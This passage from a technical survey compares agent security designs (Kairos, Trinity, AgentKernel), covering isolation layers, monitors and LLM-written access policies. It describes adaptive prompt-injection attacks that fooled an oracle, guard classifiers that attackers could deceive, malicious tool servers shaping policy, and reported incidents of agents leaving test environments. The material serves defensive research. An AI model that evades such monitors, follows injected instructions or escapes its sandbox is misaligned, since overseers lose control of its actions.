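The adaptive attacks that still succeeded targeted tasks where the user told the agent to follow a document's instructions. The oracle treated those instructions as the user's own, much as Randori accepted a false payment request. AutoDojo's attacker could see only whether each attempt worked. An attacker who also knew the policy and the oracle, as the threat model allows, might succeed more often.

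These tests did not use the microVM boundary. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so the researchers wrote an adapter that passed each simulated call to the monitor, including the tool's name and inputs. In the real system, the monitor receives only file operations and network requests, which reveal less about what the agent is trying to do. The scores are therefore evidence about the decision process when it has detailed information, not about whether the microVM contains an attacker. The researchers ran each configuration only once.

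The real isolation mechanism added a measured delay of about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to a network request, which is very little compared with the time a model takes to reply. In the AgentDojo tests, the oracle increased token use by 17.7% without attacks and 33.6% with them.

### Trinity: no language models in the trusted set

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, propose a design called Trinity that gives no LLM any authority to approve actions. The agent's model can only propose an action from a fixed list. Conventional software then allows or denies it. The TCB has five parts:

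- a parser that reads the proposed action
- a policy engine that decides whether to allow it
- a checker that labels data and blocks forbidden flows
- adapters that turn approved actions into tool calls
- a log whose existing entries nobody can change

None of these may depend on an LLM. Bhattarai and Vu argue that an attacker could fool a guard model in the same way as the agent's own model.

The paper states a theorem that no output from the agent's model can make the system carry out a denied action. The theorem assumes that the gate checks every action, always gives the same answer for the same input, and applies the policy correctly. The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions. Writing software that meets them is the difficult part, and the paper presents none.

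Trinity is a proposal with no reported implementation or test results. Bhattarai and Vu set targets for a future system, including no forbidden tool calls on prompt injection benchmarks, fewer than 5% of legitimate actions blocked, and a median decision time below 50 milliseconds.

The fixed list would suit the email assistant, which needs only a few actions, such as searching the mailbox and sending a reply. It would suit a coding agent less well, because the list cannot include running arbitrary code. Trinity also checks an action before the tool carries it out, so it would not have stopped postmark-mcp's blind copies.

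### AgentKernel: language models inside the trusted set

*AGENTKERNEL* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an "agent operating system" that controls the agent's access to its model, tools and storage. The agent reaches each of these through an adapter, and the design assumes it has no other route. Before a tool starts, AgentKernel works out which files and network addresses the tool may use. It enforces these limits through eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. The same limits apply to any program the tool starts.

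Like Agent libOS, AgentKernel is meant to prevent an agent from gaining authority by combining tools. It allows an action only if the developer, the operator and the rules for the current context all permit it:

*S*(effective) = *S*(developer) ∩ *S*(operator) ∩ *S*(context)

Suppose the developer of the email assistant permits reading, sending and deleting, the furniture company permits reading and sending, and the rules for a particular task permit only reading. The assistant can then only read. A mistake by the company cannot give the assistant a permission that the developer withheld.

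AgentKernel also uses two LLM classifiers. One detects malicious instructions in text before it reaches the agent, and the other evaluates actions that the fixed rules cannot settle. The paper's formal list of trusted components omits both, but its discussion of limitations places them "inside the trusted computing base". They belong there for any guarantee that depends on their output. If an attacker fools the second classifier, the fixed permissions and eBPF still limit what the tool can do.

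Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their TCB is large and varied. It combines an online registry that issues agents' identities, a local security service, the three adapters, operating system kernel code, cryptography and the classifiers. Checking all of this would require several kinds of expertise.

They ask whether they could remove the classifier that judges actions, if the fixed rules and eBPF can express enough. The results for the strict version of Kairos suggest that this could make the agent much less useful. They also ask whether several parties could share the registry's authority. At present, anyone who stole its signing key could forge an identity for any agent.

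The paper reports no measurements of AgentKernel's speed or security, and nobody has checked its security arguments by machine.

| | Kairos | Trinity | AgentKernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted components | Isolation layer, monitor and host; the provider, for secrecy | Parser, policy engine, flow checker, tool adapters and log | Registry, local security service, adapters, eBPF, cryptography and two LLM classifiers |
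| What the authors prove | Three guarantees that follow from the design and its assumptions | A theorem that assumes a correct gate | Security arguments without machine-checked proofs |
| What they measure | Attacks and completed tasks, through an adapter; delays on the prototype | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| Who writes the policy | The operator | People at the organisation that deploys it | Developers and operators, with the details left open |

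### The isolation layer

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that agents left their test environments (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026; OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). The isolation layer therefore belongs in the TCB.

Containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can expose the host and every other container. An agent in a microVM has its own kernel and would have to break out through the virtual machine software. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, points out that security also depends on how well programmers implement the design. *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives each job its own microVM, keeps real credentials outside it, and signs a record of each decision about what may leave it.

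In Kairos, an agent that took over the host could also take over the monitor. *Airlock* (2026) aims to protect the policy and logs even if the host is compromised. It puts the monitor in a separate virtual machine that the processor shields from the host's operating system. This removes the host's software from the TCB for the policy and logs but adds the hardware vendor. Attacks on confidential computing hardware like those described earlier could break the protection.

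### Who writes the policy

All three designs can correctly enforce a bad policy. Bhattarai and Vu accept that deciding whether an arbitrary action is safe can be impossible, and recommend starting with cautious rules. Zou and colleagues leave open who should set an agent's permissions and how to settle conflicts between organisations. Good policies are also hard to write because people rarely define their terms. A request may refer to "sensitive" data or "trusted" sites without specifying which ones, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out.

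Asking an LLM to write the rules is risky. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found that direct requests produced incorrect rules for 62.5% of the policies that were supposed to deny something. Such rules can compile without errors, so a syntax check can miss them. When a policy depended on who owned a resource, 60% of the generated versions omitted that condition. If the furniture company wanted employees to read only the complaints assigned to them, this mistake could let every employee read every complaint. These figures are for a single attempt without review, which the paper uses as a baseline for its own method.

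*ActGov* (2026) checks the policies that an LLM proposes. A solver, which is a program that searches for logical contradictions, looks for any case where the policies would break a fixed set of security rules. The system deploys the policies only if the solver finds none. This removes the LLM from the TCB for those fixed rules, but someone still has to choose the rules.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses one LLM step to translate written instructions into formal rules and another to criticise the result. On a medical benchmark, these rules covered much more of the written policy than the hand-coded rules in earlier work. But the translation step also takes descriptions from tool servers as input, so a malicious server could influence the policy meant to restrain it unless someone reviews those descriptions.

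Few of these methods have reached products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found four research papers in which people review policies written by an LLM, but no production system that does this. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent approval requests and an LLM reviewer they could barely inspect or control.

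The furniture company could write a short policy by hand that lets its email assistant reply only to the customer who complained and requires an employee's approval for every deletion. Writing a policy by hand is much harder for a general-purpose agent, because its permissions have to change with each request.
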